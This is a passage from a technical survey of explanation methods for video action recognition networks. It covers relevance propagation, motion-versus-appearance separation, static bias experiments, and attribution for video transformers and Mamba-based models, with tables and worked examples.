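| STEP | 0.145 | 0.555 | 18.71 |
| Adaptive occlusion | 0.155 | 0.671 | 0.73 |
| Adaptive occlusion, faster version | 0.196 | 0.618 | 0.44 |

Adaptive occlusion has the best insertion score and is much faster than fixed boxes because it needs fewer masks, but fixed boxes do slightly better on deletion. The faster version is worse than fixed boxes on both measures and saves only 0.3 seconds per map, so there is little reason to use it at this resolution. The comparison did not include LRP.

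Each mask follows its object from the first frame until the clip ends or the object leaves the picture, so the method measures how much the object mattered overall but not when. An object that enters after the first frame has no points of its own and may not be masked at all. Fixed boxes that cover a few frames are slower but can distinguish an early movement from a late one.

### Concepts for a whole class

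*Spatial-temporal Concept based Explanation of 3D ConvNets* (Ji, Wang and Kato, 2023) explains what a network usually relies on to recognize a class, which may matter more to someone auditing a classifier than an explanation of one clip. For each class, the method cuts 200 training videos into segments that follow objects through time, then groups the segments by how the network represents them. These groups are called concepts. A concept might be hands, sausages or grass.

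A linear classifier trained to separate a concept's segments from random videos gives a direction in the network's feature space that points towards the concept. The concept's importance is the share of the class's videos for which a small step in this direction raises the class score. For the class "bending back", the two most important concepts scored 0.94 and 0.89, and the two least important scored 0.25 and 0.26. Importance doesn't depend on the size of the increase, so a concept that raises the class score of every video by a tiny amount still gets the maximum of 1.

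Ji and colleagues tested the ranking by starting with blank videos and adding the segments of one concept at a time. The table shows how often C3D then recognised the action. With complete videos, it was right 79.6% of the time.

| Concepts added | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 22.3% | 43.3% | 58.5% |
| Random order | 21.9% | 39.8% | 55.8% |
| Least important first | 23.3% | 37.3% | 52.3% |

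The order of the concepts makes little difference. A single concept from the bottom of the ranking helped slightly more than one from the top, and after five concepts the best order was less than three points ahead of a random one. The groups may still be useful for browsing what a class contains, but these results give little reason to trust the importance scores. The method also takes the most work of those described here, since it requires the training videos, three rounds of segmentation for each video and a separate classifier for every concept.

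## Separating motion from scenery and measuring links between frames

An LRP map of a video gives each pixel in each frame a single relevance value, which does not show whether the pixel mattered because of how it looked or how it moved. *Disentangling Where and When* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) illustrates the difference with a kitchen robot that has to recognise the action "put down plate". A network that relies on the plate's appearance will fail when a hand covers the plate or a flat lid takes its place, while one that relies on the downward movement will fail when someone lowers a different object. The two networks could be equally accurate on a test set, and their relevance maps could both highlight the moving plate.

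### Subtracting the relevance of a still clip

Hiley, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions*, estimate the role of movement by taking it out of the clip. They applied their method to the 16-frame network C3D, which they had fine-tuned on UCF101:

1. Explain the original clip for the chosen class.
2. Repeat its first frame 16 times to make a still clip.
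3. Explain the still clip for the same class. Nothing moves in it, so the method attributes all of its relevance to appearance.
4. Subtract this relevance, pixel by pixel, from the frame's relevance in the original clip. The remainder is the estimate of relevance due to motion.
5. Do the same for the other 15 frames.

For pixel $p$ in frame $t$, this gives

$$R^{\text{motion}}_{p,t}=R_{p,t}-R^{\text{still}}_{p,t}$$

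The researchers repeated the frame instead of filling the clip with black frames because a sudden change to black would itself be a change over time.

In a clip of a man doing pull-ups, the original map marked most of the scene as relevant, especially the edges of objects. After the subtraction, positive relevance remained on his head and the core of his body, mainly at the top and bottom of the exercise. Relevance became negative for the background, the metal frame and a watermark. In a clip of a tennis serve, the original map hardly distinguished the ball and the player's upper body from the lawn and a building, but they stood out after the subtraction.

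These maps are plausible, but still clips are a doubtful basis for comparison. C3D learned from moving videos and may respond erratically when nothing moves. A still clip also contains information about movement, because it shows that there is none. When Hiley and colleagues classified still clips made from four frames of the pull-up video, C3D predicted "wall push-ups" for one, "golf swing" for another and "clean and jerk" for the other two. The method therefore explained the score for pull-ups in clips that C3D had classified as something else.

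The researchers also acknowledge that the two parts do not add up to the original relevance. Each still clip's map divides up that clip's own class score, not the original clip's. Suppose a pixel has a relevance of 0.3 in the original clip, which has a class score of 12, and 0.4 in a still clip with a score of 20. Subtraction gives −0.1, as if movement had counted against the class. But the pixel's share of the score is 2.5% in the original and 2% in the still clip, so comparing shares would give a positive result.

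Similarly, still frames from the pull-up video had more relevance for "pull-ups" than the same frames in the moving clip. The negative values on the watermark therefore mean only that it had more relevance in the still clips, not that it counted against the class. The border effect probably also gives the 16 copies of a frame unequal relevance, so the result may depend on which copy the user subtracts.

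### Keeping only relevance that changes

In *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models*, Hiley, Preece and colleagues (2020) criticise the earlier method for using unfamiliar inputs, producing negative values and needing more computation as the number of frames grows. Their replacement, selective relevance, starts from a finished relevance map and keeps only the relevance that changes sharply over time. This adds about a millisecond of processing time at most.

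The method applies a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector for images, along the time axis of the map. The filter's output $G_{p,t}$ estimates how fast relevance is changing at pixel $p$ in frame $t$. The selective map is then

$$R^{\text{sel}}_{p,t}=\begin{cases}R_{p,t} & \text{if } G_{p,t}>n\sigma\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\sigma$ is a standard deviation and the user chooses $n$. A pixel whose relevance is the same in every frame drops out, however high that relevance is. As printed, the condition has no absolute value, so it keeps changes in one direction only.

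The filter works on the relevance map rather than the video because many things move without affecting the prediction. Relevance where they move stays near zero throughout the clip, so the filter selects nothing there. In a jet-ski clip, the selective map kept the jet ski and dropped the surf and buoys, which were also moving.

The researchers tested the method on 1,010 UCF101 videos with $n=4$, using a C3D network that was 74% accurate. They used optical flow to check how many positions with positive relevance also showed movement. The table includes Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a more detailed gradient map.

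| Explanation | Overlap with movement, full map | Overlap with movement, selective map | Relevant positions kept | Relevance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Taylor | 27.79% | 41.09% | 7.7% | 10.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 28.17% | 36.12% | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 42.89% | 45.76% | 41.9% | 36.9% |

Selective relevance helps deep Taylor maps most, raising their overlap with optical flow by about 13 percentage points, but 59% of the remaining positions still lie where optical flow detected no movement. The overlap is only a rough guide because optical flow also detects camera movement.

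### Does stable relevance mean static bias?

The filter removed about 90% of the relevance assigned by deep Taylor. Hiley and colleagues conclude that most of what C3D used was stable over time and therefore probably scenery, which would mean the network had a strong static bias.

The threshold produces much of this result by itself. In any set of numbers, at most one in sixteen can lie four or more standard deviations from the average. Increases and decreases in relevance roughly cancel over a clip, so their average is close to zero. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of these changes, the filter can keep at most about 6% of a clip's positions, whatever the network does. The percentages in the table can be higher because they leave out positions that had no positive relevance before filtering. Because deep Taylor spreads relevance widely instead of concentrating it in a few positions,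 a strict threshold will also remove most of the relevance. The researchers recommend adjusting the threshold for each dataset and suggest a lower one.

They also argue that Grad-CAM supports their conclusion, but its maps came from a layer with only two time steps, so they could hardly change over time. Guided backpropagation, the gradient method behind Guided Grad-CAM's detail, gave different results from both. The areas it marked as relevant overlapped with deep Taylor's by only 2.8%. The researchers concede that the guided methods may explain motion better if the network is not biased towards scenery, so their choice of explanation depends on the bias it is supposed to reveal.

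A more basic problem is that relevance can move without the network using motion. A classifier that scores each frame separately and averages the scores cannot detect movement. If it recognises tennis by the ball, its relevance will follow the ball across the picture, and some of it will pass the filter. The filter can also remove relevance that does depend on motion. When a camera follows a runner, the legs stay in the same part of the picture, so their relevance may be nearly constant even if the network depends on how they move. Applying selective relevance to a frame-by-frame classifier would show how much relevance passes the filter as "motion" when the network cannot use motion.

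Posture makes motion hard to separate from static appearance in practice. In *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures* (2026), a network learned to distinguish three-pointers from free throws in basketball, and its saliency maps followed the rising arms, the release of the ball and the lift of the torso. A network that tracks the throw would produce such maps, but a network that recognises a raised arm in single frames might produce them too. A static pose can be very informative, and in the same study a single frame was already useful for identifying the player.

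### Contrastive LRP

*Temporal Relevance Analysis for Video Action Models* (Fan, Kim and colleagues, 2022) measures how many neighbouring frames contribute to a network's prediction at each frame. It uses contrastive LRP, which *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) introduced for images. Contrastive LRP addresses a known weakness of the z-plus rule, which can produce almost identical maps for different classes.

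Contrastive LRP computes two maps that start from the same class score. The first, $R$, is an ordinary z-plus map. For the second, $\bar R$, the method reverses the sign of the output weights for that class, so that relevance flows to the neurons that lowered the score instead of those that raised it. The explanation is the positive part of the difference:

$$R^{\text{contrast}}=\max(0,\;R-\bar R)$$

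Suppose two hidden neurons contribute 6 and −2 to a class score of 4. The first neuron depends equally on pixels A and B, and the second depends only on B.

| Map | Pixel A | Pixel B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-plus, $R$ | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Reversed weights, $\bar R$ | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Contrastive LRP | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Basic rule | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Z-plus rates pixels A and B equally important because it ignores the second neuron. Contrastive LRP correctly ranks A above B but exaggerates the gap, because B slightly raised the score overall.

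The example also shows that contrastive LRP does not conserve relevance. Both maps have the same total, so their difference sums to zero, and the positive values kept after thresholding at zero have no fixed total. Fan and colleagues state that the relevances still add up to the class score, which is true of the ordinary map but not of the contrastive one. This does not affect their measurements, which use only each frame's share of the total.

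### How many frames a prediction draws on

Fan and colleagues studied networks that compute a class score at every frame and average these scores to classify the video. One was I3D, a 3D convolutional network from 2017 made by extending the filters of an image network over time. Another was TAM2D, which applies image filters to each frame and exchanges information between frames in a separate step. The researchers took 8, 16 or 32 frames spread evenly over the whole video, and measured what they call action temporal relevance:

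1. **Explain one frame's score.** Apply contrastive LRP to the class score at frame $i$ and add up the relevance in every frame $j$. Call the result $a_{ij}$.
2. **Build the matrix.** Repeat this for all $N$ frames to get an $N\times N$ matrix. Row $i$ shows which frames the prediction at frame $i$ drew on.
3. **Measure the range.** In each row, find the shortest unbroken run of frames that includes frame $i$ and holds at least 97.5% of the row's relevance. The range of frame $i$ is the length of this run.
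4. **Average.** Average the ranges over the video, giving more weight to frames with higher class scores and none to frames with negative ones.

If $u$ and $v$ are the first and last frames of a run, the range is

$$r_i=\min_{u\le i\le v}\left\{v-u+1\;:\;\sum_{j=u}^{v}a_{ij}\ge 0.975\sum_{j=1}^{N}a_{ij}\right\}$$

For example, the row for frame 3 of an eight-frame clip might look like this:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
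|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevance | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

Leaving out frame 1 reduces the total to 0.95, and leaving out frame 6 reduces it to 0.96. Both are below 0.975, so the range is six frames. With a threshold of 90%, four frames are enough, since frames 2 to 5 hold 0.91. The stricter threshold makes the range depend heavily on small amounts of relevance far from frame 3, even though frame 3 holds most of the total.

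The main comparison used two datasets. Kinetics has 400 classes of human action, many of them easy to guess from the setting. Something-Something has 174 classes, such as "moving something away from something", which do not specify the objects involved.

| Network | Frames | Kinetics: range | Kinetics: accuracy | Something-Something: range | Something-Something: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
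| I3D | 8 | 5.5 | 69.6% | 6.5 | 58.9% |
| TAM2D | 8 | 4.2 | 70.5% | 6.0 | 60.2% |
| I3D | 16 | 6.6 | 72.5% | 8.2 | 62.2% |
| TAM2D | 16 | 4.9 | 73.1% | 7.3 | 63.0% |

The range was longer on Something-Something for every network, as expected if its classes depend more on movement. But networks with longer ranges were not consistently more accurate. I3D had a longer range than TAM2D in every comparison and was slightly less accurate each time. Across 15 networks, the correlation between range and accuracy was close to zero on smaller versions of both datasets.

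The design of a network directly affects its range. When Fan and colleagues widened the filters of a 16-frame TAM2D from three frames to seven, its range on the smaller Something-Something dataset rose from 8.0 to 13.4, while its accuracy fell from 68.6% to 68.1%. A sensible control would be to measure the range of an untrained copy, as Anders and colleagues did for the border effect.

When I3D received more input frames, its range covered more frames but a shorter part of the video. On Kinetics, the range covered 69% of an eight-frame input but only 41% of a 16-frame input, and both inputs span the whole video. Fan and colleagues suspected that the networks do not need long links between frames because averaging the frame scores already combines evidence from the whole video. To test this, they retrained 16-frame networks to average the scores of only one, two, four or eight frames. Networks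 that averaged fewer scores had longer ranges.

They also checked the measured ranges without LRP. For each frame's prediction, they kept a window of frames around it and replaced everything outside the window with copies of the window's first or last frame. For networks with 16 or 32 input frames, accuracy stopped improving at a window of about 8 frames on Kinetics and 10 on Something-Something. Windows set by the measured ranges gave similar accuracy. This is good evidence that distant frames are largely unnecessary for each frame's prediction, but it does not show that the network needs every frame inside the window.

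A long range does not show that a network uses motion either. The network could combine neighbouring frames only to get a clearer view of an object that is blurred or partly hidden in one of them. Range also varied little between actions. Most Something-Something classes averaged between 7.7 and 8.2 frames in the 16-frame I3D, with no clear difference between actions that people recognise by movement and those they recognise from still pictures.

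### Direct evidence of static bias

Researchers can test for static bias more directly by changing the videos and recording the networks' predictions. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) uses "static bias" to mean reliance on any static cue, including objects, and calls it "background bias" when the cue is the setting.

One cause is that classifying the videos in many datasets hardly requires motion. In *Only Time Can Tell*, Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues (2019) asked people to classify videos from Kinetics and Something-Something with the frames in random order. The frames appeared alternately on the left and right of the screen to keep viewers from seeing false movement between them. Shuffling is a better test than showing a single frame, which also removes whatever the other frames show. It made a large difference for only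 a small proportion of classes. The researchers selected 50 of the 574 classes as clearly dependent on time, 32 from Kinetics and 18 from Something-Something. Accuracy for ski jumping, for example, fell by 73 percentage points because people confused it with other kinds of skiing.

Sevilla-Lara and colleagues then compared networks' accuracy on these 50 time-dependent classes with their accuracy on 50 classes that people could still recognise after shuffling. I3D had the highest overall accuracy, 51.5%, but was only 3.6 points more accurate on the time-dependent classes than on the others. That advantage was 1.1 points for a network given one frame at a time and 9.5 points for one given optical flow instead of pictures. The researchers suggest that I3D is biased towards static classes because its filters were first trained on photographs.

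Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, looked for static bias inside the networks. They made pairs of videos with the same movement but different colours and textures, and pairs with the same frames in a different order. A unit encodes dynamic information if it responds similarly to two videos that share only their movement, and static information if it responds similarly to two that share only their frames. In the last layer of SlowOnly, a 3D network trained on Kinetics, they estimated that 38.4% of units were static and 21.4% dynamic. After training on Something-Something, the estimates were 30.7% and 28.2%.

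C2D, a network with ordinary image filters, provides a baseline for these percentages. It had about as many "dynamic" units as I3D and SlowOnly, so some of the 21.4% must reflect something other than movement, perhaps shapes that survive the change of colours and textures. The comparison suggests that 3D filters added little sensitivity to movement, which is stronger evidence of static bias than the percentages themselves.

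The study also shows why range is a poor measure of motion use. SlowFast processes a video in two branches, a slow one with few frames and a fast one with many. Kowal and colleagues found many dynamic units in the fast branch, but Fan and colleagues measured a range of only 3.7 frames for SlowFast on Kinetics, compared with 5.5 for I3D. The two results are compatible because the slow branch dominates SlowFast's class scores and movement can be visible within a few frames.

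A static cue can also override the action itself. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) used videos that show a person performing one action against the background of another, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. SlowOnly predicted the background's action in 26.24% of videos and the person's action in 11.71%. It predicted neither in most videos, so the editing may have caused other errors too. But if the background had no effect on SlowOnly's predictions, it would not have predicted the background's action more than twice as often as the person's.

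Newer models that combine video and language have the same problem to a lesser degree. With five possible answers, InternVL3-78B chose the person's action in 45.7% of videos and the background's in 48.4%, compared with 35.8% and 55.4% for SlowOnly. Larger InternVL3 models recognised the person's action more often than smaller ones but were misled by the background about as often. Giving the model more frames helped it recognise the person's action and made it less likely to be misled by the background.

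Removing the background from training videos can make a model less accurate. When Zhou and colleagues trained SlowOnly on cut-out people in a 50-class version of Kinetics, its background errors on the edited videos fell from 23.4% to 2.1%, but its accuracy on ordinary videos also fell, from 49.9% to 23.5%. Scenery is often genuine evidence of the action, so assigning relevance to a ski slope is not necessarily a fault.

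Kumar and Giese (2026), in *Appearance-free Action Recognition*, removed appearance from videos of five exercises, such as push-ups and lunges, but kept the movement. They used each video's optical flow to move either a field of noise or a set of random dots. A single frame shows almost nothing recognisable, but the action becomes visible when the video plays. Neither the networks nor the 22 human participants had trained on such videos. Guessing among the five exercises would give 20% accuracy.

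| Viewer | Ordinary videos | Moving noise | Random dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 84.0% | 78.7% |
| I3D | 94.7% | 33.7% | 23.0% |
| SlowFast | 90.9% | 30.5% | 21.8% |
| MViTv2, a transformer | 100.0% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| TimeSformer, a transformer | 93.9% | 24.0% | 20.5% |
| Kumar and Giese's model | 94.8% | 68.4% | 64.3% |

The last model has a separate branch for optical flow, and its results show that the altered videos contain enough information for a network to recognise the actions. The other networks' accuracy fell almost to chance, so their high accuracy on ordinary videos is no evidence that they can recognise an action by its movement. They may still use movement in ordinary videos, because the unfamiliar texture of the altered ones may have disrupted the filters that would detect it.

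None of these experiments tested C3D, but they found static bias in several similar networks. Hiley and colleagues were therefore probably right about C3D's bias, even though selective relevance is too weak a test to establish it.

### Separate masks for appearance and movement

The newest method returns to the idea of freezing frames, but freezes only those that the network does not seem to need. Vasu and colleagues fit two masks to each clip. The appearance mask $M_a$ has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel in every frame, and the method blurs whatever the mask leaves out:

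$$x^{\text{app}}=M_a\odot x+(1-M_a)\odot x^{\text{blurred}}$$

The motion mask has one value per frame. The method replaces each frame the mask leaves out with a copy of the nearest frame it keeps. This stops movement for that stretch of the clip, but the picture still looks natural.

Some datasets label each action with a verb and a noun, such as "wash" and "knife", and networks trained on them predict the two separately. The method adjusts both masks over 500 steps to keep the network's probabilities for its original verb and noun high while making the masks small. An extra penalty stops the appearance mask from highlighting pixels in frames that the motion mask has discarded, since those pixels never reach the network.

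On 9,385 clips from EPIC-Kitchens, a collection of first-person kitchen videos, the masks kept 10.3% of the pixels and 24.5% of the frames. In deletion tests, where lower is better, the average probability was 0.10 for the noun, compared with 0.15 for the best rival method, and 0.21 for the verb, compared with 0.50. Rival methods with larger masks often did better in insertion tests.

The two masks do not fully separate appearance from motion. Vasu and colleagues measured how strongly each mask responded to the prediction it was not meant to explain. The verb influenced the appearance mask 0.85 times as strongly as the noun did, and the noun influenced the motion mask 1.23 times as strongly as the verb did. A frame in the motion mask may therefore matter because it shows the object clearly.

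The method is weaker when a network has no separate verb and noun outputs, as on the Something-Something dataset. There it steers the motion mask towards frames with a lot of optical flow, which partly assumes what the explanation is supposed to show. With one of the two networks tested, the frames that the mask kept were enough to preserve the prediction in only 13% of clips.

The motion mask can still help an auditor decide where to look for static bias. In another set of kitchen videos, a network's confidence in the verb "wash" stayed at about 90% when the mask kept an average of only 0.8 frames out of eight. The network may have been recognising a sink or a tap instead of washing. Vasu and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test by changing the videos. For example, an auditor could film someone holding a plate still under a running tap and check whether the network still predicts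 "wash".

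## Explaining video transformers and state-space video models

C3D and I3D slide filters over a clip. Many newer video classifiers cut the clip into patches and treat each patch as a token, much as a text model treats a word. TimeSformer and ViViT (both 2021) are transformers of this kind. VideoMamba (2024) is a state-space model, which carries a running summary from token to token.

A frame of 224 × 224 pixels contains 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. With one token per patch, a clip of 16 frames becomes 3,136 tokens, plus a class token whose final vector is the input to the classifier. ViViT uses tubelets, which are patches that extend over several consecutive frames. A linear layer turns each patch or tubelet into an embedding, and the model adds a vector for its position in space and time.

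With this many tokens, explanations take a lot of memory and computation. An attention head that compares all 3,137 tokens with each other computes almost 10 million weights. During ordinary classification, the program can discard a layer's values once the next layer has used them. A backward pass needs those values again, so the program has to keep them for every token in every layer. *MambaLRP* suggests gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by storing only some layers' values but takes more time because it recomputes the others.

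### Following attention through the layers

Attention rollout avoids the backward pass. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, start from the residual connection. If $W_l$ is the attention matrix of layer $l$, averaged over heads, the layer roughly turns the token vectors $V_l$ into $V_l+W_lV_l$. They therefore add the identity matrix $I$, rescale, and multiply the layers together:

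$$A_l=0.5\,W_l+0.5\,I,\qquad \text{rollout}=A_L\,A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

The class token's row has one value for each patch, which can be arranged as a heatmap for every frame.

For example, suppose a model has two layers. In the last layer, the class token attends only to patch A. In the first layer, patch A attends only to patch B, and the class token attends only to itself. The last layer's attention alone assigns all the relevance to A. Rollout assigns 0.5 to the class token, 0.25 to A and 0.25 to B, because half of A's contribution came from B.

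Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer text model that predicts whether a verb is singular or plural. Rollout's scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out each word, compared with 0.29 for the last layer's attention. But on a sentiment classifier, rollout's correlation with gradients was only 0.13, compared with 0.09 for attention alone.

The formula gives attention and the residual connection equal weight, whatever their actual sizes. Like the raw attention weights, rollout ignores the nonlinear steps and the classifier (*Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, 2026) and produces the same map for every class (*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, 2026). *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as a description of how attention routes information, not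 of how the hidden vectors change.

*STAA* (Wang and Liu, 2024) uses even less of the model. It averages the attention weights of TimeSformer's final layer over the heads. The average over a frame's patches gives that frame's importance, and the individual patch values form its heatmap. One forward pass provides both in 0.16 seconds. A method that tested combinations of eight video segments took 5.59 seconds and gave importance only over time. In the example above, STAA would highlight patch A and miss patch B.

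The raw maps flickered and covered whole frames, so Wang and Liu keep only patches whose attention exceeds the frame's average by at least one standard deviation. They then rescale the values in each frame to run from 0 to 1. This makes the heatmaps easier to read, but a frame that received almost no attention can look as vivid as the most important one. A user needs the separate frame scores to compare frames.

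The evidence for STAA's faithfulness is hard to interpret. Wang and Liu mask the highest-ranked 70% of regions and measure how much the prediction changes. They write that a high score means a large change, but their formula subtracts the change from one, so smaller changes score higher. Filtering raised the score from 0.190 to 0.844. If the code follows the formula, filtering made the explanation worse. Their other measure checks whether the prediction changes more as they mask more of the clip, which one would expect even with a random ranking.

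### Adding the class

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, keep rollout's product of matrices but make it depend on the class:

1. Start with a relevance of 1 at the chosen class and propagate it backwards by LRP, following positive contributions only. Record the relevance $R_l$ that reaches each attention weight.
2. Compute the gradient $\nabla A_l$ of the class output with respect to the same weights.
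3. Multiply the two within each head, keep the positive values, average over the heads and add the identity matrix.
4. Multiply the resulting matrices together and read the class token's row.

With $\mathbb{E}_h$ as the average over heads, step 3 is

$$\bar A_l=I+\mathbb{E}_h\big[\max(0,\nabla A_l\odot R_l)\big]$$

Residual connections complicate step 1. If the two branches hold 1,000 and −999, they add up to 1, and a relevance of 1 splits into 1,000 and −999. Chefer and colleagues rescale the relevance of the two branches so that neither receives more in total than arrived. This conserves relevance during the LRP pass, but the method also multiplies by gradients and drops negative values, so the values in the final map do not add up to the class score.

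Xia, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Emoception*, simplify the method for ViViT, which they trained to predict from game footage whether a player's arousal would rise, fall or stay the same. They considered direct LRP prohibitively expensive, so they replace $R_l$ with the attention weights themselves. They also average attention and gradients over the heads before multiplying them:

$$\bar A_l=I+\max(0,\;\mathbb{E}_h[A_l]\odot\mathbb{E}_h[\nabla A_l])$$

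They rescale each row to sum to one, multiply the layers, and copy each tubelet's value to every frame it covers. This gives every frame a map, but the maps cannot show changes within a tubelet.

Averaging attention weights and gradients over heads before multiplying them can hide evidence. Suppose two heads attend to a patch with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the gradients are 1 and −1. Multiplying within each head gives 0.8 and −0.2, and setting the negative value to zero before averaging gives 0.4. Averaging first gives a gradient of zero, so the patch gets a relevance of zero.

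In both gradient-based methods, the identity matrix can outweigh the attention terms, because attention rows add up to one but their products with gradients can be tiny. If each link in the two-patch example had a value of 0.01, patch A would receive about 0.01 and patch B 0.0001, because B's route uses two links. The map would then depend almost entirely on direct links to the class token, and multiplying the layers would give nearly the same result as adding them. The balance also depends on the scale of the class scores, since doubling every score doubles the gradients without changing which class scores highest.

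| Method | Backward computation | Depends on class | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | None | No | Values, feed-forward layers, classifier |
| STAA | None | No | The same, and all layers before the last |
| Chefer and colleagues | Gradients and relevance | Yes | Evidence against the class, relevance beyond the attention weights |
| ViViT hybrid | Gradients | Yes | Evidence against the class, LRP relevance, differences between heads |

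A full LRP decomposition covers most of these omissions and need not use much more compute or memory than the hybrid, which already requires a backward pass and its stored values. CP-LRP, which Ali and colleagues developed for text, needs only a modified gradient. The objection that LRP uses too many resources is stronger against software that computes relevance separately at every layer.

### Do rankings carry over from convolutional networks?

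Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 explanation methods on eight image classifiers, using the same 1,000 photographs. One of the classifiers, ViT-B/16, is the kind of image transformer that TimeSformer and ViViT extend to video, though the study did not test video.

The table shows how often a map's highest point fell inside a box around the object. A random point falls inside the box 61% of the time. Swin-B restricts attention to local windows, and EfficientViT-B2 replaces softmax attention with linear attention, which requires less compute.

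| Method | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| AttnLRP | not applicable | 0.83 | not tested | not tested |
| Attention rollout | not applicable | 0.64 | not applicable | not applicable |

The methods' rankings correlated at only 0.35 on average between models, and at 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, fell from near the top to below chance on ViT-B/16. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to the formula for its weights, which divides by a sum that can come close to zero when every token attends to every other. Grad-CAM itself failed on EfficientViT-B2, where linear attention spreads information so evenly that the last layer's features no longer mark the object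 clearly.

Rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16 when the researchers slightly altered the photographs, but its maps were nearly flat, and a map that barely depends on the picture will be stable for that reason alone. AttnLRP took 57 milliseconds per photograph and rollout took 41, which is further evidence that LRP on a transformer does not have to be slow.

The box test measures plausibility more than faithfulness, because a faithful explanation of a network that relies on the background should place the highest relevance there. The test is also lenient. When the researchers used exact outlines for six of the methods, none placed more than 60% of its total relevance on the object. The models also differ in size, not just design. Even so, the reversals are so large that a method's success on C3D doesn't justify trusting it on a video transformer without testing it again.

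### LRP for state-space models

State-space models have no attention matrix to display. A selective state-space model such as Mamba, the basis of VideoMamba, updates its running summary, or state, at each token. In the simplest case, with one number per token,

$$h_t=a_th_{t-1}+b_tx_t,\qquad y_t=c_th_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the input, $h_t$ the state and $y_t$ the output. The coefficients $a_t$, $b_t$ and $c_t$ depend on the input, so a token can affect how much of the earlier state remains. One can rewrite this recurrence as an attention matrix, but *READ* calculates that for a 16-frame clip the matrices would take up 56 GB for a single block of one VideoMamba model and 1.3 TB for all its blocks.

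*MambaLRP* instead adapts the backward pass, with new rules for three operations:

- **Activation.** Mamba's activation function multiplies a value by its own sigmoid. The method holds the sigmoid constant, so relevance passes through unchanged.
- **Recurrence.** It holds $a_t$, $b_t$ and $c_t$ constant, which makes the recurrence linear. The basic rule then divides the state's relevance between the new input and the old state:

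$$R(x_t)=\frac{b_tx_t}{a_th_{t-1}+b_tx_t}R(h_t),\qquad R(h_{t-1})\leftarrow\frac{a_th_{t-1}}{a_th_{t-1}+b_tx_t}R(h_t)$$

- **Gate.** Each block multiplies the output of the recurrence by a gate computed from the same tokens. Each factor receives half the relevance.

The old state also receives relevance through its own output, $y_{t-1}$. Normalisation layers follow CP-LRP. As with transformers, a program can implement all of this by marking values as constants and computing gradient times input.

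Of the three rules, the recurrence rule matters most. On an image classifier built from Mamba blocks, the gap between deleting the least relevant pixels first and deleting the most relevant pixels first was 4.72 with all three rules. It fell to 0.14 without the recurrence rule, 4.02 without the gate rule and 4.62 without the activation rule.

The all-to-signal rule, which assigns no relevance to the gate, reduced the gap to 3.59. This reverses the result for LSTMs, probably because Mamba's output gate acts once per block and not at every time step. MambaLRP does use the all-to-signal rule for the coefficient $a_t$, which acts like an LSTM's forget gate.

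An experiment in *READ* suggests why the output gate should receive a share of the relevance. *READ* ran VideoMamba on one clip with gates saved from another. The model predicted the class of the clip that supplied the gates in 88% of 40 pairs from Something-Something and 92% of 40 pairs from Kinetics. When *READ* transferred the recurrence coefficients instead, this happened in at most 2% of pairs.

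### READ, step by step

READ needs no backward pass. VideoMamba scans the tokens in both directions and then predicts from the class token. The class token comes last in the backward scan, so its state there contains information from every patch, and READ calculates how much each patch contributes.

**Unroll the recurrence.** Substituting each state into the next gives the final state as a sum with one term per input:

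$$h_T=\sum_{s=1}^{T}\Big(\prod_{r=s+1}^{T}a_r\Big)b_sx_s$$

Suppose every $a_t$ is 0.5, every $b_t$ is 1, and the inputs are 4, 2 and 1. The state is first 4, then $0.5\times4+2=4$, then $0.5\times4+1=3$. By the end, the first input has been halved twice and the second once, so each input contributes 1 to the final state of 3. MambaLRP's recurrence rule gives the same answer by working backwards. It splits 3 into 2 for the old state and 1 for the last input, then splits the 2 equally between the first two inputs. The two methods differ in how they treat the rest of the network.

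A real state has many components, so each term is a vector. READ passes each term through the block's gate and output weights to get token $p$'s contribution $m_p^{(\ell)}$ to the class token's vector in block $\ell$. It then projects this contribution onto the class to measure how much it changes the class score.

The classifier's own weights are a poor guide, because a normalisation layer comes before them and removes the vector's length. A contribution that only makes the vector longer changes no score and should get no credit. The gradient of the class score $f$ through the normalisation leaves this part out, but it changes as the vector grows. The median block moves the vector by 24% of its length, and the first block by 97%. READ therefore averages the gradient along each block's step, from the old vector $r^{(\ell-1)}$ to the new one:

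$$g^{(\ell)}=\int_0^1\nabla f\big(r^{(\ell-1)}+u\,m^{(\ell)}\big)\,du,\qquad \phi_p^{(\ell)}=g^{(\ell)}\cdot m_p^{(\ell)}$$

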